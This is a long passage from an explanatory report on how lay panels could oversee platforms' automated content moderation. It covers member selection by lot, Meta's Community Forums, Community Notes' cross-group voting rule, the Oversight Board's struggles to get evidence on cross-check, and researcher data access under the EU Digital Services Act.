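Platforms do not consistently tell the Centre whether they follow its decisions, but some users have benefited. TikTok accepted the Centre's decision in favour of a Romanian user whose account it had suspended over a post that was not hate speech. Meta restored a Czech photographer's artistic nude, in which the nipples were already blurred, about three months after the photographer complained.

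Compliance was much worse for the posts that organisations reported. The Centre sent the platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three groups, and knows of only a handful that they carried out. In the other cases the platforms rejected the decision or didn't reply. In March 2026 another group, Vigilia Tech, submitted hundreds of disputes over racist comments on Instagram about a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. Many of the comments compared Black players to monkeys. By the time of its report, the Centre had reviewed 20 comments and found that all of them broke Meta's rules, but several were still online.

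In one year, the Centre reviewed the content in about 45 times as many disputes as the Board decided in 2024, and its users have a legal right to a hearing. But the Board can make Meta restore or remove each post it rules on. The Digital Services Act lists following decisions like the Centre's among the ways very large platforms can reduce systemic risks. This gives the Centre some leverage beyond the single case, because a regulator could ask a platform why it ignored a thousand such decisions. That would require a record of which decisions the platform carried out, and platforms have not yet supplied the information to complete one.

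## Choosing the members

A lay panel can claim to speak for users in a way that the Oversight Board's experts cannot. The strength of that claim depends on how the panel recruits its members, and the best way to recruit them depends on which users the panel should represent.

### Whom the panel represents

A panel that represents all users suits general questions, such as how strictly to enforce a nudity rule. But most users seldom have a post removed or receive a threat, so the panel's members may have little first-hand experience of wrongful removals or missed violations.

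The most frequently moderated users know more about wrongful removals. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts that Facebook removed, cites research indicating that political conservatives, transgender users and African-American users experience moderation more often than other users. A high rate of removals doesn't prove that the removals were wrong, but these users can tell a panel which ones to check. The people most harmed by what stays up know more about missed violations. Some of them have left the platform because of abuse, and others never joined, such as a journalist whom users attack on a site where she has no account.

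The choice of members can determine a panel's conclusions before anyone looks at a post. On the invented platform with 10,000 posts a day, members who consider a missed violation and a wrongful removal equally bad should choose the threshold of 0.95, while members who consider a missed violation 20 times as bad as a wrongful removal should choose 0.60. Selecting only people who have lost accounts, or only people who have received threats, may therefore decide the threshold.

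Some people experience both wrongful removals and abuse that the filter misses. For example, people who reclaim a slur may have their own posts removed and also receive the same word as abuse. A panel that advises on filter thresholds needs people with experience of both kinds of error, along with users who have experienced neither. A panel that only reviews account bans can reasonably give more seats to people who have been banned.

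### Volunteers, elections, appointments and lots

Open volunteering is cheap and attracts people who want to do the work, but it favours those with free time and strong opinions, and an organised group can sign up together. Meta tries to limit this in Community Notes, where users write and rate short notes that add context to posts. According to the Oversight Board's March 2026 opinion, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, contributors must be over 18, have an account more than six months old, and have either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. Meta then admits people from a waiting list gradually and at random.

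Meta also excludes anyone whose account has broken its rules on the most severe harms, including terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. The rule is understandable, but it would also exclude someone whose account the software had wrongly flagged for one of these offences. A panel that reviews wrongful bans needs an exception for people who dispute the finding.

Election gives members a mandate and lets users vote them out. But users who don't know the candidates will tend to choose names they recognise, which favours popular creators. If each voter can support 12 candidates for 12 seats, an organised 51% can fill every seat. Proportional voting reduces that problem but doesn't stop people from voting with several accounts.

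Letting outside organisations appoint members brings in people who know a community's language and the abuse it receives, as digiQ did for Slovak. However, whoever chooses the organisations has a large say in who sits on the panel, and a platform could pass over its harshest critics. Appointees may also feel bound to defend their organisation's position. If the organisations send their own lawyers and policy staff, the panel will have no lay members.

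Selection by lot gives everyone on a list the same chance of an invitation, which makes the panel much harder for an organised group to capture. Nobody has to campaign, and people who would never volunteer may agree if asked. The main weakness is that many people decline, and those who accept may have more time or more interest in the subject. Gastil (2018) reviews dozens of studies in *The Lessons and Limitations of Experiments in Democratic Deliberation* and concludes that organisers can bring diverse samples of people together to deliberate, but that extreme disagreement and poor handling of conflict can spoil the discussion.

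In a random draw from a platform's list of accounts, someone with five accounts has five chances of being chosen. A list of active accounts also leaves out people whose accounts the software has disabled. The organisers should remove duplicates as far as they can and add recently disabled accounts. Since the platform holds the list, an outside body should make the draw and publish its method.

### The arithmetic of a random draw

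A random draw is fair to each individual, but it can easily leave a whole group off a small panel. If a group makes up 10% of users, each seat has a 90% chance of going to someone outside it, so a 12-seat panel has a 28% chance (0.9^12) of including no one from the group. With 24 seats, the chance falls to 8%. The table gives this chance for groups of other sizes.

| Group's share of users | 12 seats | 24 seats | 48 seats |
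|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 28% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 54% | 29% | 9% |
| 2% | 78% | 62% | 38% |

If five separate groups each make up 10% of users, a random draw of 12 members has an 85% chance of leaving out at least one of them. Enlarging the panel helps groups of 10% much more than groups of 2%, and a panel of 48 can't easily discuss a case together.

Balanced selection by lot has two steps. The organisers first invite a large number of people at random and ask those who accept about a few traits, such as age, region and language. They then draw the members at random within limits that guarantee balance on these traits, for example six people from each of two language groups.

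A small panel can balance only a few traits. Two languages, three age bands and a division between heavy and light users already make 12 combinations, one for each seat on a 12-member panel. Balancing also can't correct for traits that nobody measured. If people who distrust the platform ignore its invitations, a panel with the right ages and regions may still be too trusting. Organisers can check for this by putting the same few questions to panel members and to a sample of people who declined.

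### Meta's Community Forums

Meta's Community Forums are the largest test of this kind of recruitment by a platform. Meta lists five forums, most of them run with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The Stanford forums use Deliberative Polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the late 1980s, according to Democracy Technologies. Organisers survey a representative group of people, give them information and time to discuss it, and survey them again.

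| Date | Subject | Countries | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Climate misinformation (pilot) | Brazil, France, India, Nigeria, United States | 257 |
| December 2022 | Bullying and harassment in the metaverse | 32 countries | 6,488 |
| October 2023 | Generative AI | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 |
| October 2024 | AI agents | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 |
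| November 2025 | AI agents, with other companies | India, United States | 503 |

Polling firms recruit a sample for each country, and the organisers provide devices, internet access and childcare to people who need them. Participants read briefing materials and then meet online in groups of 8 to 10. Software runs these meetings and allots speaking turns. Between discussions, participants question a panel of experts.

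The December 2022 forum came closest to content moderation. According to Meta, participants considered how far the owner of a virtual reality platform should be responsible for acting against bullying, including in closed spaces. No forum on the list reviewed individual moderation decisions. The series therefore shows that a company can recruit a broad range of people in many countries, but not that these people can audit an AI system.

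*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) compares participants' opinions before and after the discussions at the October 2023 forum. This shows whether people changed their minds, which an ordinary survey can't do. To attribute a change to the discussion, organisers also need to survey similar people who did not take part. Meta helps to develop the briefing materials with Stanford and outside experts, and a company could influence the result through the options it presents. A panel should have both critics of the platform and the platform's staff check its briefings.

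A large number of participants also doesn't ensure that each discussion is diverse. If the organisers assign people at random to groups of 8 to 10, a minority that makes up 10% of participants will be absent from 35% to 43% of the groups. The final survey will include its members, but many other participants will never hear from them. Gastil's review also warns that a lack of diversity can prevent meaningful disagreement, so balance matters in the small groups as well as in the overall sample.

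Meta's overview of the forums gives one specific example of how it used the results. The company says the metaverse forum played a "direct role" in its decision to offer mute assist, which uses automatic speech detection in public virtual spaces. Outsiders can't tell whether Meta would have added the tool anyway. Meta also says that it takes the findings to its product and policy teams and that the effects may take time, but participants have no role in checking after the forum ends, whereas members of a standing panel can follow up six months later.

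### How composition changes decisions

Reserved seats go further than balancing, because they can give a group more places than its share of users. A panel of 12 might reserve three seats for people who have had an account wrongly disabled, even if such people make up less than 1% of users. Whether this changes the panel's decisions depends on how differently those members judge posts.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) tested this with software in *Jury Learning*. They trained a model on a large set of comments that many people had rated for toxicity, to predict how each rater would judge a new comment. A moderator could then fill 12 seats by race, gender and political affiliation. The software drew 100 juries of raters who fitted those seats, predicted their verdicts, and took a typical result.

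Sixteen moderators from Discord and Reddit chose juries for an imaginary platform. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the original data implied, and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors. Most said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and many gave more seats to groups that the sample comments had attacked. The juries' predicted verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on an average of 13.6% of comments. Two raters chosen at random disagreed 46% of the time on these comments, compared with 37% on the others.

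The 13.6% figure probably overstates the effect of jury composition alone. The standard classifier did not model individual raters, so some verdicts may have changed because the new model was better at predicting opinions. A better comparison would run the new model twice, once with the moderators' juries and once with the original mix of raters. The jurors' opinions were also predicted, and real members might persuade one another.

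The same study gives good evidence that a panel member can't be assumed to speak for everyone in their group, since people in the same group often disagreed. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, a model that made the same prediction for every rater was wrong by an average of 0.90 points. Adding raters' group memberships reduced the error only to 0.81, while adding information about each individual reduced it to 0.61.

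A panel should therefore ask a member in a reserved seat for her own view rather than her group's. Reserving two or three seats for a group is better than reserving one, because the rest of the panel can then hear members of the group disagree. When the whole group's view matters, the panel can invite comments or commission a survey.

Gordon and colleagues also built a tool that finds the smallest change in a jury that would reverse its verdict. This can show a panel how much a close decision depended on its membership, but a platform could misuse it to choose a jury that will agree with the platform. The researchers also warn that a company might use simulated juries to avoid blame for its decisions. They recommend publishing the composition of any jury and keeping the company responsible for the results.

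### Whether people accept a lay panel

Lay membership doesn't automatically make decisions more acceptable. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed 93 US Facebook users decisions about contentious posts. The researchers randomly attributed each decision to a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users, and randomly varied whether the post stayed up. Participants answered five questions about matters such as trust and fairness, which gave a score with a 20-point range.

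Expert panels scored about 1.7 points higher than juries and 1.8 points higher than algorithms, although the researchers had expected juries to do best. The study found no clear difference between juries and algorithms, or between contractors and any of the others.

Agreement with the outcome affected the score more than the type of panel did. Each step on a five-point scale of agreement raised the score by about 1.9 points, slightly more than the gap between a jury and an expert panel. People who completely agreed gave scores about 7.4 points higher than people who completely disagreed. A panel can't expect its selection method to win over people who dislike its verdicts, though agreement may matter less for less contentious posts.

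When participants compared all four processes, 28% called the jury the most trustworthy and 27% called it the least. Of the 24 people who explained why they trusted it least, 13 expected jurors to apply their own beliefs and nine thought random selection was not enough. One objected that jurors "could be just about anybody", a concern a panel can address by publishing how it selects and prepares its members. Participants had seen only short descriptions, so these answers reflect first impressions.

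People who sit on a jury may feel differently from bystanders. In Fan and Zhang's 2020 experiment with digital juries, 82 participants either saw a platform's decision, voted without seeing other votes, or discussed the case in an online chat for at least four minutes before voting. They considered the juries more legitimate, trustworthy, equal, fair and caring than the platform's process, but not more effective, and 55% liked the platform's process least. They disagreed about whether a jury's verdict should be binding or only a recommendation. Most people affected by a panel will never serve on it, so Pan and colleagues' survey of bystanders is the better guide to public acceptance.

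Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, tested several kinds of lay jury in a nationally representative US survey of 3,000 people. Respondents rated the legitimacy of each decision-maker, assuming they disagreed with its verdict on whether a post was harmfully misleading. They rated expert panels above ordinary lay juries. Lay juries were rated higher when they were larger, were nationally representative or politically balanced, required members to have relevant knowledge, and let them discuss the case. The best-designed juries were rated close to the expert panels. These results support balanced selection and discussion, though attitudes to experts and juries may differ outside the United States.

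### Requiring agreement across opposed groups

A panel with members from opposed groups still has to decide whether a simple majority is enough to make a decision. Community Notes, which began on X and which Meta later copied for its own apps, instead requires agreement between people who usually disagree. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) explains that a large number of "helpful" ratings is not enough unless they come from users diverse enough that political leaning does not predict the ratings.

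In simplified form, X's published method models each rating as

rating = *m* + *r* + *h* + (*v* × *w*),

where *m* is the average of all ratings, *r* is how generous this rater usually is, *h* is the note's general helpfulness, *v* is the rater's viewpoint and *w* is the note's appeal to that viewpoint. The software estimates these numbers from past ratings, and the note needs a high *h*. If 90% of one side and 10% of the other rate a note helpful, the viewpoint term accounts for the gap between them, and *h* reflects only the middling average of 50%. If 70% of both sides rate it helpful, *h* is higher.

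Few proposed notes are published. Meta reported in September 2025 that it published about 6% of them, according to the Oversight Board. The Board also cites a study of X from January 2021 to January 2025, in which 8.3% of notes achieved helpful status and 87.7% were still waiting for more ratings. Some of the unpublished notes were no doubt poor, and the system sets a high bar by design. But another study cited by the Board found that users never saw the note on 74% of misleading X posts for which someone had proposed an accurate one.

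Publication is also slow. The Board gives average delays on X of both 26 hours and 65.7 hours, apparently because the studies measured from different starting points. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports an average of 65.7 hours from a post to its first helpful note, and 21.7 hours from when a note was written to when it reached helpful status, which is close to the other study's 26 hours. The medians were much shorter, at 15.3 and 6.2 hours respectively, so a minority of very slow notes raised the averages. Even 15 hours can be too long for a post that spreads quickly. During the 2024 riots after the Southport attack in England, five prominent accounts that had spread falsehoods published 1,060 posts, only one of which received a note.

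The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match* compares the roughly 900 notes that Meta published in the United States in the first six months with fact-check labels on about 35 million Facebook posts in the EU over the same period. The gap in coverage is real, but one fact-check can lead to labels on many copies of a claim, so the ratio doesn't measure the difference in how much checking people did.

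A panel would face the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Suppose it has six members from each of two opposed groups, and each member has a 70% chance of supporting a finding in the first group and a 50% chance in the second. If they vote independently, a simple majority of all 12 will support the finding about 67% of the time. If the rule requires support from four of the six members on each side, that falls to about 26%. A platform could also block every finding by winning over three members on one side, a quarter of the panel.

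When a vote fails, Community Notes leaves the post up without a note, but a panel that reviews removals would leave the AI system's decision in place, which favors the system's decision in every divided case. A panel could require cross-group agreement only for major recommendations, such as rewriting a rule, and let a smaller number of members send a case for further investigation. It should publish the vote when the groups split.

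The method can also miss the division that matters most. X's algorithm represents disagreement along a single line, and Meta has not indicated that its version differs. An expert told the Board that if contributors in some country divided most clearly over a football star, the algorithm might learn that division and overlook politics. If two large groups share a prejudice against a third, both could also support a harmful note about that minority. A panel divided equally between left and right could make the same mistake about a religious or linguistic minority. Reserving seats for minorities helps only if the voting rule gives those members some influence, such as the right to publish a dissent or require a second review.

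### Pay, language, terms and turnover

Community Notes contributors are unpaid, and in a public comment to the Board, Renée DiResta and Alexios Mantzarlis called their work "data labor" that benefits platforms. An unpaid panel would lose people who can't afford to give up the time, which would undo some of the balance achieved by the draw. Pay should cover preparation as well as meetings, with childcare and internet costs added. A fixed fee per session is safer than a fee per case, which rewards haste, or a reward for particular verdicts, which damaged the League of Legends Tribunal.

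Language can exclude people even when invitations reach them. Meta's Community Notes worked in six languages at the time of the Board's opinion, and the Board had received evidence that notes in languages other than English are much less likely to be published on X. A panel that meets only in English will select for fluent English speakers, whatever its recruitment targets. Interpreters can solve this problem in meetings, but members who judge posts need to read them in the original. A platform with many languages may therefore need separate language groups to review cases, with members from each group on a central panel.

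The length of a term should reflect how long the work takes to learn. Members who leave after three months may have only just learned how the system works, while those who stay for five years may know its staff better than its users. Eighteen months is a reasonable starting point, though none of these studies tested it. If four of the 12 members leave every six months, two-thirds of the panel will always have at least six months' experience. Longer service may also reduce bias, though slowly. Kwan and colleagues found that Taobao's jurors favoured their own side less as they gained experience, and that adding jurors may not be an efficient way to reduce this bias.

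Rotation could also make a panel's standards depend on who is sitting. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) reconvened the same online juries under new pseudonyms, so that members didn't realise they had met before. The juries were about as consistent as individuals, partly because discussion strengthened members' shared leanings. This is reassuring about chance variation, but a consistent group can still repeat the same mistake. Replacing some members at regular intervals gives the panel a chance to notice such mistakes.

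Some members will leave early. If each has a 20% chance of leaving within a year, the chance that all 12 stay is only 7%. The organisers should draw substitutes at the start and replace each person who leaves with someone from the same group in the balanced sample, or the panel will slowly lose its balance.

People are more likely to stay if their work has an effect. On X, most note writers see most of their notes go unpublished, and the share of notes rated helpful has broadly fallen since May 2024, which the study of the programme's sustainability identifies as a possible threat to retention. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that the number of submitted notes rose by 59% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%, so the total number of ratings grew by only about 3%. X now allows AI systems to write notes as well, but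 people's willingness to rate them still limits how many it can publish. A panel that uses software to find more cases will likewise have too few people to review them unless it adds members or limits its caseload.

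## Getting the evidence

Panel members need a full file for each case they review, and a much wider set of records for an audit. A screenshot and a one-line reason aren't enough for even a well-chosen panel to judge an AI system. Each missing item prevents the panel from reaching a particular conclusion, so it should agree on the list of records with the platform before it starts work.

### The file for one case

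| What the panel needs | What it can't conclude without it |
|---|---|
| The post as users saw it, with the conversation around it | Whether the words were a threat, a quotation or a joke |
| The original language, with notes from a local speaker | Whether a phrase is abusive where the user lives |
| The rule as it stood that day, with its exceptions and internal guidance | Whether the decision was wrong at the time |
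| The score, the threshold and the model version | Whether a different threshold would have prevented the error |
| Each step, and who or what took it | Where the error began, and whether other posts share it |
| The action and its dates, including any penalty on the account | How much harm the error did |
| The notice as sent | Whether the user could understand the decision and answer it |
| The appeal, with the user's explanation and the reviewer's role | Whether anyone took a proper second look |
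| For a ban, the account's earlier violations, restrictions and unusual activity | Whether the ban was justified |

The rule needs a date because platforms change their rules and sometimes lose them. In 2021 the Oversight Board reported that Facebook had removed a post and then found that, for three years, it had lost a policy exception that clearly allowed the post. A panel that received only the rules Facebook's reviewers were using would probably have upheld the removal.

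The panel also needs to know which parts of the rule the decision-maker could apply. At Meta, only specialist teams could apply some exceptions, such as the one for newsworthy posts, according to the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*. When Meta briefed the Board, about 0.01% of the content it had identified for enforcement reached those teams through cross-check, Meta's programme of extra review. An ordinary reviewer could therefore follow instructions exactly and still remove a post that the full policy allowed.

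A record of each step can show that no review took place. In one part of Meta's cross-check program, an algorithm flagged posts that Meta might be about to remove by mistake and queued them for human review. If nobody reached a post within two to four days, the system carried out the original decision. Reviewers found that 70% to 80% of the posts they did reach broke no rule. If a post's file recorded only "sent for secondary review", a reader could not tell whether a person had checked the post or the time had run out.

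The same record shows whether the decision affects other posts. When the Oversight Board examined two fake nude images of public figures, one from the United States and one from India, it found that Meta had put only the American image in the bank its software uses to find copies. Meta had relied on press coverage to identify images for the bank, and the Indian case had none. Meta added the Indian image after the Board asked about it.

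A score helps identify the remedy for a wrong decision, though it doesn't show whether the decision was wrong. If the threshold is 0.80, raising it slightly would have spared a harmless post that scored 0.81, but probably not a harmless post that scored 0.99. A language model may return a verdict without a usable score, in which case the panel should ask for the instructions the model received and its recorded output.

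Panels need the longest case file when they review a ban. In the June 2026 case about a disabled Instagram account, Meta told the Oversight Board that the account had broken six policies within a year, and described its strikes and restrictions. The Board also had a statement from the journalist the account had threatened, but none from the account holder, because Meta had referred the case itself. Some commenters said strangers had taken over their accounts and caused the bans. To check such a claim, a panel would need login records as well as posts.

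### The records for an audit

| What the panel needs | What it can't conclude without it |
|---|---|
| A full list of decisions in a set period, to sample from | How often the system errs |
| Content the system left up | How many violations it misses |
| Results by language, region and affected group, with totals | Whether errors fall more heavily on some users |
| Dates of changes to models, thresholds and rules | Which version of the system the results describe, and why they changed |
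| Exemptions and special review queues | Whether the platform treats users alike |
| The platform's own accuracy tests, with their methods | Whether its published figures are credible |

It is easy to forget to ask for the dates of removals and threshold changes. On the invented platform with 10,000 posts a day, 38% of removals are wrongful at a threshold of 0.80 and 14% at 0.95. If the platform raises the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 halfway through the audit, about 30% of removals in a sample from the whole period will be wrongful, which is not the rate at either threshold.

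Platforms often change several things at once. Meta's *Human rights report* for 2025 says that in January the company loosened its rule on hateful conduct, aimed its automated detection at the most serious violations, and began to require much more confidence before its systems removed a post. If wrongful removals then fell, any of these changes could be the cause. A panel with weekly figures and the date of each change would have a better chance of separating their effects.

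Exemptions can also make a sample misleading. Meta told the Board that it applied about a thousand "technical corrections" a day, which automatically blocked certain penalties for accounts it had chosen in advance. It did not say how many accounts benefited or what kind they were. A sample of removals alone would miss the posts that these exemptions protected.

Results by group may not exist, because platforms don't usually know a user's religion or ethnicity, and collecting that information would create a new privacy risk. Meta told the Board during the cross-check inquiry that it still had to define which populations suffered from too much or too little enforcement. A panel can sometimes compare posts instead of people, such as posts in two dialects or posts that mention different religions. This shows how the system treats a subject or a way of speaking, but not whether it treats users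 from one group worse.

### What the Oversight Board asked for and received

The Board publishes how many of its questions the company answered. Facebook fully answered 130 of the 156 questions about decisions published up to June 2021, partly answered 12 and declined 14. For the cross-check opinion, Meta fully answered 58 of 74 questions, partly answered 11 and left five unanswered. Some replies took months. In the 2026 account case, Meta answered every question.

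Those response rates are high, but they give a trivial question the same weight as a crucial one. In several early cases, Facebook declined to describe a user's previous behaviour, saying it was irrelevant. The Board could not test that claim without seeing the record.

#### The incomplete account of cross-check

The most serious failure came in 2021, when Facebook asked the Board to rule on the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts and advise on how to treat political leaders. The referral didn't mention cross-check, a programme the Board hadn't known to ask about but believes covered many such leaders. Facebook disclosed the programme only when the Board asked whether ordinary moderation had applied to Trump's account.

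Facebook also said that cross-check affected a "small number of decisions". In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published details from internal documents that Frances Haugen had provided, and Facebook then admitted to the Board that it shouldn't have used that phrase. The number was small only compared with the millions of decisions the company made each day. The Board concluded that the team responsible for giving it information had "not been fully forthcoming".

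Facebook's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) gave a different account of these events. It said that the company had already explained the system on its website, as the Board had recommended, and was "proactively" asking for more advice. Facebook had published an explanation, but the Board found that it gave no meaningful information about how accounts got onto the list. Facebook also made its request after the Journal's reports and the Board's public call for openness.

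The Board then asked repeatedly for the list of protected accounts. Meta refused, saying privacy law prevented it from naming them. The Board had legal advice that Meta could have dealt with the privacy problem and disclosed much more. Almost five months after the first request, Meta sent a version without names. It gave each account's type, its country and language where the user had chosen them, and whether Meta classed it as "civic" or as a partner. For a quarter of the Instagram accounts, all of these details except the type were missing or negative.

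Even this limited list helped show that 20% of the protected accounts were in the United States and Canada, which had only 9% of Facebook's monthly users. But the "civic" label covered both government officials and candidates who opposed them, and "partner" covered both news organisations and celebrities. The Board therefore couldn't tell whether journalists and dissidents in a given country had the same protection as the people in power.

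The Board also couldn't establish whether cross-check made decisions more accurate. Meta supplied overturn rates, which ranged from 30% to 90% over different periods for accounts on the list, but the Board saw no sign that Meta tracked the accuracy of the final decisions.

To guard against a similar omission, a lay panel could ask in every case whether any other list, programme, exemption or experiment affected the decision, without needing to know its name. The panel should ask a named manager to confirm the answer in writing, so that there is a record of who gave it if it later proves incomplete. The panel could still be misled, as the Board was until a whistleblower came forward, so staff should have a safe way to contact it.

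#### Accuracy figures in confidence

The Board also asked Meta to publish the results of its internal checks on how accurately people and software enforce the hate speech rule, in a form that allows comparison between languages and regions. Meta said it would instead share accuracy data with the Board confidentially. It later said it had launched a first version of a new measurement system and would share figures as the system matured. In 2026, the Board had still not received the figures, according to its summary decision *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil*.

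Confidential figures would let the Board see whether, for example, enforcement was much worse in Arabic than in English, and press Meta to improve it. But Arabic-speaking users would not learn of the problem from those figures, and outside researchers could not check how Meta had calculated them. An overseer that accepts figures on these terms may lead the public to think it has verified the system, even though it cannot disclose what it found.

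In the same decision, the Board returned to a request that Meta measure the prevalence of attacks on particular groups, such as antisemitic or Islamophobic posts. Meta had declined, citing limited resources. The case involved an antisemitic post that Meta had left up until the Board asked about it, and without the measurement nobody outside Meta can tell how typical that mistake was.

### What the Digital Services Act makes available

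The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give outsiders some of this evidence. When a platform restricts a post or an account, it must send the user a statement of reasons that describes the action, the facts behind it and the rule or law applied. The platform must also tell the user whether software detected the content or made the decision, and how to challenge it. A panel can ask users for their copies and obtain part of a case file without the platform's help. The statement doesn't have to include the score, the threshold or the model version.

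All but the smallest platforms must also send their statements, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission, which anyone can search or download. With an analyst's help, a lay panel could count the decisions that a platform describes as fully automated and track them by rule and date. If automated removals under one rule suddenly double, the panel can ask what happened that week. But the database doesn't contain the posts, so members can't judge whether the decisions were right. It also doesn't list content that a platform decided to leave up. The platforms write the entries themselves, and a vague entry under a broad heading is of little use.

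Platforms must also publish transparency reports that include indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate. The largest platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language. This doesn't guarantee figures for Arabic or Turkish, which are not official EU languages, however many people in the EU post in them. Lay members can read the reports without applying for access, but they need to know first what each figure measures. An overturn rate on appeals, for example, covers only decisions that were appealed, so it is not an error rate for all decisions.

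The Oversight Board asked Meta for the number of account restrictions in each region and country, with reasons. Meta pointed to its EU reports, which cover the member states, and marked the recommendation complete, though it described the recommendation as only partly implemented. A panel outside the EU, such as one in Brazil or Kenya, would learn little about its own country from those reports.

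#### Access to public posts

The Act also gives researchers two kinds of access to data, with different requirements. Since 2023 the largest platforms have had to let qualifying researchers collect publicly visible posts. Researchers apply to the platform itself. X accepted only 4.7% of requests, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026). *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that X offered researchers the equivalent of a commercial service that anyone could buy for $5,000 or more a month.

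The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing this access. Its reasoning makes access easier for groups outside universities. According to netzpolitik.org's *Digital Services Act*, the Commission rejected attempts to make access depend on payment, membership of an institution or location in the EU. It treated a wait of more than two months as an unlawful delay. It also held that qualifying researchers may scrape public posts (collect them automatically) without the platform's permission.

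In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the NGO Democracy Reporting International free access to public data for research ahead of Hungary's elections. The court confirmed that researchers can sue where they are based. The organisation had lost an earlier case because the court thought it had waited too long, so a panel that is refused data should get legal advice within weeks.

On 15 July the Commission accepted X's revised plan, in which the company promises free access to large volumes of data, faster decisions on applications, and terms of service that allow eligible researchers to scrape. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, warns that the public knows little about the plan's details. He suggests that researchers test the promises by applying, and notes that a tracker of earlier applications to X had recorded no grants of direct access.

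A non-profit panel could therefore qualify for access to public data in its own right. It would have to study risks to the EU as a whole, disclose its funding, protect the data and be independent of commercial interests. A panel that a platform pays for may struggle to meet the condition of independence.

Public data is best for finding missed violations, because those posts are still online, unlike posts that were wrongly removed. A panel could collect posts as they appear and check a week later which have gone, but it couldn't tell from this whether the platform or the user had removed them.

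#### Access to internal data

Since October 2025, "vetted researchers" have been able to apply for non-public data, which could include records of moderation decisions. They must belong to a research institution, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?*, so a lay panel can't apply on its own. The panel could take a question to a university, whose researchers would have to show that the work helps explain a systemic risk in the EU. An audit of hate speech enforcement might meet that test, but a dispute about one user's post would not.

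*Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a guide by the law firm Matheson, sets out how a researcher gets access to a platform's data. A national regulator assesses the application, and the regulator in the country where the platform is established makes the final decision. For most of the largest platforms, that regulator is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes, and the two sides may go to mediation. The regulator can withdraw access if the researcher stops meeting the conditions.

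Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). None had yet led to access, a Commission official confirmed in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). A panel that began work then could not have relied on this route for its first audit. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) reports an expert group's finding that researchers in Britain also still face significant barriers to studying online harms.

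### Objections to sharing, and the cost of each remedy

Platforms have some good reasons to withhold evidence. Each has a practical remedy, but every remedy leaves the panel knowing less about the system or relying more on someone else.

#### The privacy of the people who posted

Users who appeal can learn in advance who will read their file. The Oversight Board's *Data Policy* (2026) explains that Meta uses these users' information so that the Board can consider the appeal. A random audit sample also includes posts by people who never appealed and may not want strangers to read them. The platform and the panel will need legal advice on how to handle those posts.

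Redaction, the removal of names, faces and other identifying details, reduces the intrusion, but it can also remove context needed to decide the case. A rude message may be harassment from a stranger but a joke from a friend, and a reclaimed slur means something different when an outsider uses it. Platform staff who redact the text can also hide details that embarrass the platform, so an independent clerk should do the work, and members should be able to ask for a particular detail.

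A panel can also see the full file and redact only what it publishes. The Board did this in the account case, where it left some details out of its published decision so that it wouldn't add to the harassment of the journalist. Members see all the evidence this way, but they must be trustworthy, and readers of the decision can't check everything.

#### Material that is illegal to view

Lay members must not receive suspected child abuse images. In many countries it is a crime to possess or view them without special authorisation, and looking at them can do lasting harm. But a panel can't ignore moderation decisions about such images, because many people who commented on the account case said Meta had wrongly accused them of posting them.

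Tiered access can let a panel review decisions about images that its lay members cannot legally handle. A specialist body with the legal authority to handle the images checks a sample of the decisions and reports how many were wrong. Lay members judge how the platform handled the appeals from the notices, the times of the appeals and whether a person reviewed them.

The drawback is that members have to accept the specialists' verdict on the content. That is reasonable if the specialists are independent of the platform, but much less so if they are its staff. Tiers can also divide a panel when the material is merely confidential. If two of 12 members see the full evidence, the other 10 will tend to follow them. Rotating this access among lay members spreads the influence, though each new person needs training and a background check.

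#### Help to people who evade the filter

A spammer with a list of blocked phrases can avoid them. The risk is much smaller for other information, such as how many wrongful removals a platform tolerates. ClueBot NG's operators publish its false positive limit, and Wikipedia still uses the bot. Professional spammers are more determined than most vandals, but a platform that withholds a particular detail should have to explain how it would help them.

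Members can review sensitive details through secure viewing, in which they read the material in a supervised room or on a locked device and can't copy it. They still learn most of what they would from a copy, but they can't show a puzzling phrase to someone in their community who might understand it. Long sessions in a controlled room also favour people with free time. A university or another outside host should run the room, because a platform could record which files members open and use that to prepare its defence.

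#### Trade secrets

Companies may refuse to show their code, their models or the exact signals they use. The Act allows a platform to object to a request for such internal data, but the platform must then propose another way to provide access. A lay panel seldom needs the code, but it does need to know, for example, how many posts in Portuguese the system removed last month, or whether it would remove the same picture with an English heading.

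An independent technician can run a panel's queries inside the company and return only the results. This may give the panel more insight than documents would, since the technician can rerun the system on altered posts. But members have to rely on someone whose work they can't fully check. A small choice, such as whether to count an edited post twice, could change the result, and a technician who hopes for more work from the platform may make such choices in its favour.

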